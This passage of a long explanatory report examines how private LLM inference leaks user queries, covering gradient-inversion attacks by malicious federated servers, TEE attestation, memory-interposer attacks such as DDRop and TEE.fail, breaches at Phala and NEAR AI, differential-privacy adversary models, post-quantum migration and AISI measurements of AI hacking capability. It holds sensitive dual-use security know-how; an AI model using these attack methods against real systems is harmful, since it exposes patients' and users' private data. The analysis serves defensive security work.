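| Homomorphic encryption | Ciphertexts | The cipher holds | Text hidden, but often not its length | Minutes to hours per token |
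| Multiparty computation | Random-looking shares | The servers don't collude and usually follow the protocol | Text hidden, but often not its length | Seconds to minutes per token, with gigabytes of traffic |
| Shuffled states | The model's internal numbers in a different order | Nobody can match them to tokens | An attack recovered nearly every prompt | About three seconds per token in PermLLM |
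| Cascade | Some of the tokens | The servers follow the protocol, don't collude and can't fill the gaps | No proof, but it resisted the attacks tested | Several servers, but little extra computing |
| Differentially private text | Altered text | The guarantee covers the right secret | A limit set by ε | Worse answers |

The patient wants a good answer within a minute or so. Cryptographic methods are too slow for that with a large model, and adding enough noise to her text to hide her medicine would probably make the advice useless. For questions like hers, the clinic might do better to run a small model on its own machines, even if the answers were somewhat worse than the best models would give.

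### A training server that sends out a rigged model

The difference between honest-but-curious and malicious servers is especially large in federated training. Suppose several clinics want to train a model together without sharing their records. A central server sends each clinic the current model. The clinic uses its own records to compute how the model's weights should change, and sends these changes, called gradients, back to the server.

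Gradients can reveal the records they were computed from. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each item in a record by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The gradient for the constant is some number δ, and the gradient for each weight is δ times the matching item. If only one patient's record affects the neuron, the server can recover each item by dividing its weight's gradient by the constant's gradient. With gradients of 17 for the age weight, 0.4 for the lithium weight and 0.5 for the constant, the patient is 34 and has a lithium level of 0.8.

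Normally many records affect the same neuron, so the division gives only a weighted average. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes a passive server, which sends out an unmodified model and studies the gradients it gets back, from an active one, which may change the model's weights and constants first. An active server can set these so that some neurons respond to only one record. The division then gives the server that exact record, while the clinic believes it is taking part in ordinary training.

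Fowl and colleagues (2022) and Boenisch and colleagues (2023) were among the first to describe such attacks. Fowl and colleagues let the server change the model's structure, which a careful clinic might notice. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can't change the structure and knows only the range of possible values in the records. But it still assumes that the clinics use the weights they receive without checking them.

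The standard defence is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of all the clinics' gradients. This protects individual clinics well if the server is passive and the group is large. It helps less against an active server, because if a neuron responds to only one record across all the clinics, that neuron's part of the sum still comes from that record alone. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a malicious server could reconstruct data from the summed gradients and then plant a hidden flaw in the model. The paper suggests that ELSA, a stronger protocol that checks whether the server has combined the gradients correctly, might help, but such protocols still take a lot of computing resources for models with billions of parameters.

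The clinics could also inspect the model before training on it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical test for suspicious weights. The test takes little computation, and the paper presents it as a defence against all known attacks of this kind. That claim dates from June 2025, so it can't cover the attacks published in 2026. A server operator who knows the test can also look for changes that pass it.

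## Processing requests inside attested hardware

Cryptography can hide the patient's question from the company that runs the model, but a large model then takes minutes or hours to answer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so the machine's operator should not be able to read what is in it. A model inside a TEE answers much faster because it works on unencrypted text. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed report of which software is running in the TEE, which customers can check before they send anything.

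### From attestation to answer

Suppose the clinic's host runs its model on servers of this kind. The TEE is then usually a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), together with a graphics processor in a matching protected mode. A request goes through six steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement, and any change to the software changes it.
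2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one there.
3. The tablet sends a random number and asks for an attestation. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and the random number, which proves that the report is new.
4. The tablet checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that nobody has switched on debugging, and that the measurement matches the published one for the host's software.
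5. The tablet encrypts the question, along with a fresh key for the answer, so that only the TEE can read them.
6. A program inside the TEE decrypts the question and passes it to the model. It encrypts the answer with the tablet's key and sends it back.

The clinic's router can still forward the request, but it holds only the encrypted text, the account key and the name of the model. Miller (2026) points out in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that such a gateway handles whatever is sent outside the encryption.

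At the reseller Venice, that included the key used to encrypt the answer. A researcher known as KTibow found that Venice's server rewrote this key on every request, so an insider or intruder there could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the problem. In the steps above, the tablet avoids this problem by sending the key inside the encrypted part.

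### The chip maker, the authors and the checker

The tablet has to trust the chip maker, which designs the isolation and holds the key behind every attestation. If the isolation has a flaw, or the company certifies a fake chip, all six steps can succeed while someone reads the question.

It also has to trust the software's developers. A program that forwarded every question to a third party could still get a valid attestation, because the measurement only identifies the code. Someone therefore has to read the code and confirm that it produces the published hash. Miller says volunteers do most of this work, and the only professional audit he knows of in this area is a 2025 audit of dstack, the software that the providers NEAR AI and Phala both build on. The findings of the dstack audit on Phala's website include an underdocumented root of trust and a library that did not check for revoked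 credentials.

The program that checks the attestation can be wrong too. On Intel machines, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the attestations, and the checker downloads a description of the genuine enclave to compare against. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) describes a critical flaw in dcap-qvl, a library that Phala maintains for checking these attestations. Versions before 0.3.9 did not verify the signature on the description, so an attacker could forge one and get a fake quoting enclave accepted. A tablet using one of those versions could then have trusted a false attestation.

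Some checks ran only if an application's developer asked for them. In a later update to dstack, Phala made several of these checks compulsory and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the gaps. The patient can't do any of this checking herself, so she relies on the developer of the clinic's app to have done it and to refuse the connection when a check fails.

### Apple, Meta and Google

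Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose relay and blind tokens hide the sender, runs on Apple's own chips. In its 2024 description of the system's security, Apple counts its own staff among the possible adversaries, along with attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain or the data centre. Apple tries to make physical attacks on servers expensive on a large scale, and to prevent someone who controls a few servers from steering a chosen person's requests to them, but it doesn't promise that nobody can physically break into a server.

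Sending each request to a random server protects a single request better than a long history of requests. If attackers control 10 of 10,000 servers, a given request has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching one of theirs. If someone sends 500 requests, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent, although the attackers may not know who sent it.

Apple records each release of the server software in a public log, and its devices will not send data to a server whose measurement is not in that log. Researchers can download the software and run it on a Mac, and Apple has published the source code of some components.

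Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Meta's engineers named three kinds of adversary: malicious or compromised insiders, suppliers with access to components, and users who attack other users. Their scenarios include an insider with physical access to the servers. An outside company keeps the log of software hashes, so Meta can't secretly change it.

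The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and found that it loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement. An insider could have used those settings to run extra code without changing the attestation. Meta then added checks on the settings.

Private AI Compute, which Google announced in November 2025, runs models on Google's own AI chips. Google said that nobody but the user, not even Google, could see the data. NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system, found that timing in the relay could help identify users, but rated the risk low because so many people's traffic passes through at once. It also concluded that the design protected users well from individual insiders, but not from a decision by Google as an organisation. At launch, Google gave outsiders mainly a technical description and NCC Group's report to inspect, which was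 less than Apple had provided.

All three companies make both the service and the app that checks it. An outsider who studies Apple's server software still depends on Apple's phones to reject a server that runs different software.

### The market in 2026

Smaller companies sell the same kind of protection to developers. In March, 0G (2026) announced a service that runs on machines contributed by strangers, each with an Intel processor and Nvidia H100 or H200 graphics processors. Each machine creates a signing key inside its TEE and signs every answer with it. The attestation ties that key to the hardware. The signature lets a customer confirm which key signed the answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone else read the question.

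According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the company offers one program that verifies attestations from its own machines and those of several rivals, including 0G, NEAR AI and Tinfoil. The connections from the customer to the gateway and from the gateway to a Phala model both use encryption keys that an attestation covers. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was also testing private inference.

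0G says in a press release that its design makes unauthorised access to data "physically impossible". Researchers had already shown that this was not true of the Intel technology the design uses.

### A circuit board under the memory module

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor, which encrypts everything it sends to them. An attacker can plug a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a module to watch or disturb the encrypted traffic. Researchers published three such attacks in autumn 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. In all four, they assumed that the attacker also controlled the server's ordinary software.

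| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | What it exposed | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel; a forged start-up report on AMD | Intel Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
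| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Protected memory and a forged measurement on Intel TDX | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without altering it. The encryption they target always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, so an attacker can learn which encrypted value corresponds to which data. By watching the memory while the processor signed an attestation, the researchers recognised enough intermediate results to calculate the signing key.

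A stolen signing key is more dangerous than a stolen conversation because whoever holds it can produce a valid-looking attestation on an ordinary, unprotected computer. Every client that accepts the key will accept that attestation, so the patient's question could be exposed because of a machine on another continent. TEE.fail also showed how to make work running unprotected on Nvidia's graphics processors appear protected. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but only clients that check for revocation will reject the key.

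Battering RAM and DDRop both attack the memory. Battering RAM redirects the processor to a different address, which the newer DDR5 memory prevents. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains how researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google got around this protection by making the memory discard updates. Their interposer causes an error in a write command and cuts the wire on which the module would report it. The old value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

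In the attack on Intel TDX, the attacker first writes a chosen value to memory. Intel's trusted firmware then tries to overwrite it with blank entries to set up a page table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The interposer drops those writes, so the processor reads the attacker's value as a genuine entry. This gives the attacker's virtual machine access to memory that belongs to someone else's virtual machine.

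The researchers used this to read a victim's memory. They also switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its contents as plain text and restored the original settings to hide the attack. They showed both results only in TDX's default mode. They could also overwrite a machine's measurement so that their own software would pass the tablet's check in step 4.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical interference with memory is outside the threat model for these products, and AMD said it planned no fix. This position has some merit, because a remote attacker can't plug in a circuit board, and a well-run data centre has guards, cameras and locked racks. The chip makers also left out protection against stale data because applying it to all of a server's memory would slow the server down.

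The researchers reply that a data centre's operator has physical access by definition, as do its technicians and anyone who can compel the operator to let them in. Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud company itself. DDRop needs only brief access to insert the board, and a technician could do that during an ordinary repair.

The importance of this objection depends on who owns the machines. A technician at a large cloud company would risk being fired and prosecuted, and might not know which server held valuable data. On a network like 0G's, the owner may be a stranger who keeps the server in his own building and can work on it for as long as he likes. In that case, the exclusion removes much of the protection the customer wanted from the hardware.

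After the DDR5 attack of 2025, Phala told customers that they did not need to do anything and promoted "Proof-of-Cloud", a scheme to verify that a machine is in a known data centre. This would make it harder to use a stolen key on a computer at home. But customers would again have to trust the data centre's staff, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The break-in at Phala

Phala serves models only from trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to ENTER.CO's summary of the company's preliminary incident notice, an attacker compromised a server that handled OpenRouter customers' requests for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. The compromise occurred on 21 and 22 October and may have continued until 8 November. The attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

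Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), the catalogue page for that model, carries the label "GPU TEE" and offers an attestation and a signed receipt. But Miller, who links to Phala's later, more detailed report, writes that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. This configuration left the server open, and the attacker reached it through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Requests to the server therefore lacked the protection that the label suggested, and the attacker did not have to defeat the processor's encryption.

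Miller connects this break-in with the Dragos study and thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped it. That is plausible for an attacker who came in through the dashboard. It is less reassuring about Phala's procedures, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode.

Miller and ENTER.CO both count Phala among the providers that OpenRouter removed but did not name. Phala's traffic from OpenRouter was between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, and stopped after that date.

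It is unclear from these facts whether a careful customer would have noticed. If the bypass mode changed the measurement or prevented the server from producing an attestation, a client that checked the model server should have refused to connect. If the client checked only Phala's gateway, it might have received a valid report and sent the request on to an unprotected machine. Someone who used OpenRouter's ordinary service was in an even weaker position, because OpenRouter decrypted the request and connected to Phala itself. It is also unclear how many customers' requests the attacker read, and whether Phala issued signed receipts for them.

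Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier attack that bypassed the hardware protections in a different way. Phala rents protected virtual machines to customers, and on 31 May an attacker found that some of the commands for changing a machine did not check who owned it. The attacker replaced a machine's startup script, which runs after the customer's secrets are decrypted, with one that copied those secrets to an outside server. Saving the change restarted the machine, so the new script ran immediately.

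About 100 machines were exposed in this way. Phala says correctly that the processors and the chain of attestations were unaffected, but an attestation that a customer had checked on 30 May would not have covered the new script. The attack went on for about a day before a customer noticed something odd. Phala had written the faulty command with an AI coding assistant. The assistant's code looked up machines in a way that skipped the ownership check, and neither the tests nor the human reviewers caught the error.

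### A flaw inside the enclave

An attacker could read requests at NEAR AI even though they were inside working TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that someone gained control of one server by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the intruder reached systems outside the TEE and took the account details of about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 agents. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the company suspended its cloud service during the investigation.

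Miller traces the break-in to two weaknesses. SGLang has a command for updating a model's weights that can execute data it receives as code. An administrator's password is meant to protect this command, but NEAR AI had never set one. Only NEAR AI's proxy stood between the command and the Internet, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

The lack of a password was publicly visible. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had been reviewing every release of the service's software since July. It noted in August that the commands needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It did not discover that one command could run code, or that the proxy had a vulnerability.

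Attestation worked as designed. The processor correctly identified the software, but the software had a flaw. NEAR AI's report acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the program that reads the data. The company fixed its servers and said it would examine that program as closely as the TEE it runs in.

A model server is hard to check because it has a lot of code, which changes every few weeks. It has to accept requests from the public, manage graphics processors and load files of many gigabytes. A small program that only decrypted a message and looked up an answer would be much easier to check, but it couldn't run a language model.

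### Answers and traffic

Even flawless software may send information out of the TEE as part of its job. If the clinic's assistant ran inside a TEE and searched the web for "stopping lithium first trimester", the search company would receive those words as before. An attestation could prove which assistant had sent them. Similarly, if the published code writes part of each question to a log file outside the TEE, the measurement will match, but an intruder could still copy the file. Logs at NEAR AI exposed two customers' account keys.

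A TEE doesn't hide the size and timing of messages, so an eavesdropper on the network can still study a streamed answer. The host can too, since it carries the traffic, and it can time the messages more precisely. It can also see how hard the processor is working and for how long. Random padding inside the TEE would disguise the sizes. An attestation could show that the server uses this padding, but only to someone who had read the padding code and worked out how much it hides.

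## How a leakage claim changes with the assumed adversary

Chip makers and the researchers behind the DDRop attack disagree mainly about whether to assume that an attacker can reach a server's memory modules. A leakage claim that holds against one adversary can fail against another who differs in one respect, so it helps to treat an adversary's strength as several separate quantities.

A one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis starts from one adversary, changes a single quantity, checks whether the claim still holds, and restores the original value before changing the next. For example, the claim might be that the man with the laptop can't tell whether the patient asked about lithium. At the start, he works alone with one computer, records the packets of a single question, and knows that about one patient in a hundred asks about the drug.

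| Quantity | Change | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | He learns that she has bipolar disorder | A weak hint from the packet sizes may convince him |
| View | He gets into the router | He reads the question |
| Number of observations | He records her questions for a year | Weak hints add up |
| Power to interfere | He alters packets as well as recording them | Little, because TLS detects the change |
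| Collusion | The search company shares its logs with him | He finds the query sent during her visit |
| Computing power | He rents a million computers | None, because trying every 128-bit key would still take about 10¹⁶ years |
| Time | He keeps the recording until the 2030s | A quantum computer might decrypt it |

The clinic would waste its money on longer keys for the cipher, since more computers don't help this adversary.

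### Prior knowledge

Pure differential privacy, the version with δ = 0, lets an observation multiply the odds of any hypothesis by at most *e*^ε. If the adversary gave the hypothesis a probability *p* beforehand, the highest probability he can reach is

*e*^ε *p* / (1 − *p* + *e*^ε *p*).

A prior of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. These can rise as high as 2.7 to 99 at ε = 1, and 2,981 to 99 at ε = 8.

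| Prior | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| 1% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 is therefore strong protection for a random nine-digit number, and almost none for a suspicion that someone already half believes.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, extended this formula to attackers who pursue many people at once or settle for an approximate answer. They also used their bounds to work out how small ε must be to protect a particular kind of secret in a language model's training data. They measured the attacker's advantage,

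(ceiling − prior) / (1 − prior),

which is how far the ceiling lets him move from his prior towards certainty, and required it to stay at or below 5 percent.

An ε of 17.8 was enough for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for names in a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, and 0.25 for nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves. The last value is so low because many people choose 123456789. The formula implies that the researchers gave the most common password a prior of roughly 18 percent, and a different estimate would change the 0.25.

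Protection also varied between people in the same dataset. At ε = 1, the limit on the attacker's advantage was far below 5 percent for a typical password but 24 percent for the most common one. A test that plants only random secrets would not reveal this difference. A patient's medicine is more like a popular password than a random number, because a few drugs account for a large share of prescriptions.

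These limits hold only if people's records are independent. If two sisters' records both point to the same inherited illness, the attacker gets two chances to learn about it, but the formula counts only one.

### The number of messages

Imagine a test of packet sizes that is right 60 percent of the time about whether a patient takes lithium. An observer who applies it to *n* messages, where *n* is odd, and accepts the majority verdict is right with probability

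Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from *n*. For 25 messages this is about 85 percent, and for 101 messages about 98 percent.

The calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent, but real errors tend to repeat. The test may be wrong every time for a patient who writes unusually long questions. If the assistant sends the same stored answer twice with the same padding, the second recording adds nothing. Suppose the test is right 70 percent of the time for half the patients and 50 percent for the rest. It is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but a majority vote over 25 messages is right only 74 percent of the time, and more messages cannot raise that above 75 percent. Dependence between messages can also help the observer, because a follow-up question may reveal what the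 first one left out.

The value of extra messages also depends on the prior. If one patient in a hundred takes lithium, a verdict of "lithium" is right 1.5 percent of the time after one message and about 5 percent after 25 independent ones. If half the patients take it, the figures are 60 and 85 percent. The main weakness of changing one quantity at a time is that an analyst who varied the number of messages only at the lower prior might conclude that the number hardly matters.

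### Six attackers and one training method

The effects of view and interference are harder to calculate, so researchers have measured them on trained models. DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy, limits how much each example can change the model at each step and then adds random noise. Its privacy proof allows for an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model and can tamper with the gradients. A server that coordinates training for several clinics might have these powers, but a customer who queries the finished model does not.

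*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested six attackers, each trying to guess whether a model's training data included one particular record. The weakest could only query the finished model. The second could plant a malicious training example, and the third could also see every intermediate version of the model. The fourth could change the planted example as training went on, the fifth could tamper with gradients directly, and the sixth could choose the whole dataset as well.

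The weakest attacker targeted an image classifier trained with a proven limit of ε = 4. This attacker recognised the target record in 1.7 percent of the runs that used it and wrongly claimed to recognise it in 0.2 percent of the others. From these rates, the researchers could be confident only that ε was at least 0.31. The strongest attacker matched the proven limit in a test at ε = 2, so nobody can prove a tighter limit for DP-SGD without restricting the adversary.

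The gap between 0.31 and 4 overstates how pessimistic the proof is. The observed rates correspond to an ε of ln(0.017/0.002), or about 2.1. The figure of 0.31 is lower because it allows for chance in only 1,000 trials. The researchers were limited by processor time, since these trials and the tests on other datasets and values of ε took 3,000 hours in total. Roughly half the gap therefore comes from the number of trials. A better attack with the same limited access might close some of the rest.

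### From recognising a record to reconstructing it

Recognising a record is easier than reconstructing it. In 2022, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes assumed a strong adversary, who knows every training record except one, and asked how well he could reconstruct the missing record. They call a training method (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if his probability of reconstructing that record to within an error of η is at most γ.

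Under pure differential privacy, the adversary's chance of guessing a secret is at most *e*^ε times his chance before seeing the model. This limit is useful for secrets that are hard to guess. For a prior of 50 percent at ε = 1, however, it is a useless 136 percent, whereas multiplying the odds by *e*^ε gives a limit of 73 percent. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives limits specifically for DP-SGD, with the prior as an explicit input.

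*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) then considered a less informed attacker, who is uncertain about the other records and has only a general idea of the population. It also classified attacks by aim, prior knowledge, number of targets and measure of success, and used the classification to analyse birth records that Israel's health ministry had released with differential privacy.

More recent work has mostly kept the strong adversary. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows all the other records and the population, and watches the whole training process. It divides the adversary's reconstruction error by the error of the best guess from the prior alone. A ratio of 1 means training revealed nothing useful, and a developer can calculate a limit on the ratio before training. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*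 (2025) also assumes an adversary with substantial knowledge of the database, and leaves weaker or "average" adversaries to future research.

### Worst-case or realistic?

The main argument for assuming the strongest possible attacker is that nobody can list everything an attacker might know. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, recommends making no assumption about an attacker's knowledge, which "avoids losing sleep" over the question. Earlier definitions such as *k*-anonymity depended on what the data looked like, and attackers still extracted sensitive information from records with many details per person. A limit that holds for any prior still holds when attackers gain unexpected abilities, so developers who relied on such a limit did not have to recalculate it when language models learned to identify people from their forum posts.

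But the strong adversary is partly a mathematical convenience. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows the sum of the gradients from every record but one. The adversary can subtract this sum from what he observes to get the target's contribution plus noise. The paper acknowledges that such knowledge is "not realistically available" and that analysts assume it to simplify the proofs.

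Cummings and colleagues argue that in many settings this adversary is too strong to help anyone choose ε. Protecting people from him may require so much noise that a health ministry's statistics become useless. Many developers of machine-learning models aim for an ε of 10 or less. Swanberg and colleagues quote another paper's description of this target as "undocumented but still widely used". At ε = 10, an adversary with a prior of 50 percent can raise it to 99.995 percent. Developers who choose an ε near 10 are therefore relying on a weaker adversary, usually without describing him.

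A lower ε doesn't necessarily mean more privacy. According to Nasr and colleagues, a simple analysis of DP-SGD gives an ε far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, while later analyses give less than 10 for the same algorithm. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) points out that such tighter analyses don't change the actual loss of privacy, because they assume the same attacker and only describe the attacker's limits more precisely.

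Assuming a realistic adversary has drawbacks too. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) observes that a stranger, a relative, a government and a company differ in knowledge, resources and aims, so no single "realistic" adversary can represent them all. It also warns that designing for the average person protects people unequally. In the clinic, a patient with a rare illness could be less protected than one with a cold.

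*Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) assumes a slightly weaker attacker, who has to estimate some of what the standard one already knows. This change gives much stronger limits for a common way of adding noise. The paper recommends that developers publish these limits only alongside the worst-case ones. Swanberg and colleagues similarly warn against using their figures as a general excuse for weaker protection.

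*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) suggests that worst-case reasoning is natural when the consequences of a leak would be immense, and that it may otherwise be better to plan for the most likely outcome. It also matters whether the developer can enforce the assumed limits on the adversary. A hospital can refuse to publish intermediate versions of a model, but it can't control what a patient's employer already knows. Even an enforceable limit may achieve little. Nasr and colleagues found that the final model alone was almost as useful to an attacker as all the earlier versions together.

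The term "worst-case" is also narrower than it sounds. The adversary in these proofs may know every record except one, but cannot read the last one. The company that trains the model can usually read every record, and a guarantee about the finished model doesn't restrict that company.

### Recordings that outlast the encryption

The TLS handshake between the tablet and the router relies on public-key cryptography. Breaking today's methods would take an ordinary computer thousands of years but a powerful enough quantum computer only hours, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026). No such quantum computer is known to exist, but some experts see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031.

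An attacker can record the encrypted connection now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later" or "store now, decrypt later". Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) claimed on 2 December 2026 that attackers were already doing this. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* points out that a later upgrade can't protect data already captured.

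The danger depends on how long the secret matters. If the clinic replaces its account key every month, a key recovered from a recording decrypted in 2031 will be useless. The patient's question could still harm her then, and perhaps her child decades later. To forge a server's attestation, which is digitally signed, an attacker needs the quantum computer before the tablet checks the attestation, because a forgery made in 2031 can't change what the tablet accepted in 2026.

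Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that it protected the majority of human traffic on the company's network by October of that year, and the share had reached 73 percent by December 2026. Businesses are adopting it more slowly, and ITPro's *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* cites a forecast that only 27 percent of them worldwide will use it by 2030. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. The clinic's connection to the router might therefore have post-quantum protection while the router's connection to the host lacks it, and a recording of either would contain the question.

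The new methods also depend on assumptions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards, one for agreeing on keys and one for signatures. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes the standards use, it would need much more computing power than earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical.

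Official reactions differed in tone. The NSA called unspecified discoveries by AI companies "a significant threat", while the US government said in a joint statement the same day that it saw no immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography in use. According to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*, the NSA also signed that statement. The US standards institute said a day later that it remained confident in its standards. Cloudflare's chief executive said companies had seen information they could not yet make public, so outsiders can't assess it. The published evidence supports a faster move to the new standards and gives no reason to think anyone can break them today.

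The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. If a hospital releases a table of statistics with an ε of 1 in 2026, the table will still have an ε of 1 when quantum computers arrive.

### An assumption about skill needs a date

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, suggests how quickly AI models may become able to carry out attacks that developers sometimes dismiss because they require an expert. The institute measures the length of hacking task that an AI model completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need.

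In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

Over two years, task length grows eightfold if it doubles every eight months and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, which would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one. A developer who planned a two-year product around the November estimate would have had to change the plan within three months.

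AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in three of ten. These networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them.

The trend is also uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. AISI limited how much text a model could process per task, so its results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. The tests don't measure skill at traffic analysis or at breaking into a well-defended model host, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that an attacker's skill will stay the same for years.

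AI is also changing how much confidence a long expert review can give. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that the AI model Mythos Preview improved the best known attack in 60 hours, effectively halving the scheme's key strength. The finding affected no system in use, but anyone who assumed that attackers were no better than the reviewers would have overestimated HAWK's strength.

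Assuming "an attacker without expert skills" means little unless the developer gives a date. If the developer instead specifies "an attacker with the best AI model on public sale in May 2026", someone can check the assumption again a year later.

### Claims and the assumptions behind them

| Claim | Assumption | When the assumption changed |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-anonymous records hide individuals | The attacker knows few details about each person | Attacks on more detailed records revealed sensitive information |
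| A language model trained at ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice | Attackers are much weaker than the proof allows | Nasr and colleagues' strongest attacker reached the proven limit in a test at ε = 2 |
| A large ε protects secrets in training data | The secrets are random | At ε = 10, Swanberg and colleagues' limit allowed near certainty about the most common password |
| TLS hides the topic of a chat | Only the words reveal the topic | Whisper Leak recognised a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing |
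| Shuffled hidden states conceal a prompt | The server has to find the right shuffle | An attack that tested one token at a time recovered nearly every prompt |
| A host with zero data retention keeps no prompts | Every system at the host obeys the flag | MiniMax's systems opened links from flagged requests days later |
| A relay hides the sender from the host | The two operators keep their records apart | Anyone with both sets of records can match questions to addresses |
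| Protected hardware hides data from the machine's operator | The operator can't tamper with the memory | A circuit board costing less than $200 exposed protected data |
| HAWK signatures withstand the best known attacks | Attackers are no better than expert reviewers | An AI model found a much stronger attack in 60 hours |

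## How developers can state and justify their assumptions

A developer can't know which assumption about an adversary will fail next, but can write the assumptions down so that other people can check them and notice when one no longer holds. A complete claim about leakage has nine parts:

1. **Secret:** the information that the claim covers, and related information that it doesn't.
2. **Observers:** every party that carries, stores or processes the message, and anyone else who can watch the traffic.
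3. **Powers:** what each observer knows beforehand, sees, can change, can compute and can pool with others, and over how many messages.
4. **Excluded attacks:** what the claim leaves out, with reasons.
5. **Allowed leakage:** what each observer will learn even if everything works.
6. **Measure and value:** how much that can help an observer, as a number where possible.
7. **Evidence:** the grounds for believing each assumption.
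8. **Period:** the dates and software versions to which the claim applies.
9. **Withdrawal:** the events that would make the developer take the claim back.

### What existing guidance asks for

Two guides for Internet engineers cover much of this list. Rescorla and Korver require the designers of a standard to consider at least six attacks: eavesdropping, replaying old messages, inserting, deleting or modifying messages, and posing as each side to the other. Designers must also describe the residual risk, meaning what can still go wrong with the defences in place. Rescorla and Korver's model statement, about password logins, shows readers both an assumption and how it usually fails. The login is described as secure only as long as nobody can guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters, and two common ways of obtaining one are listed.

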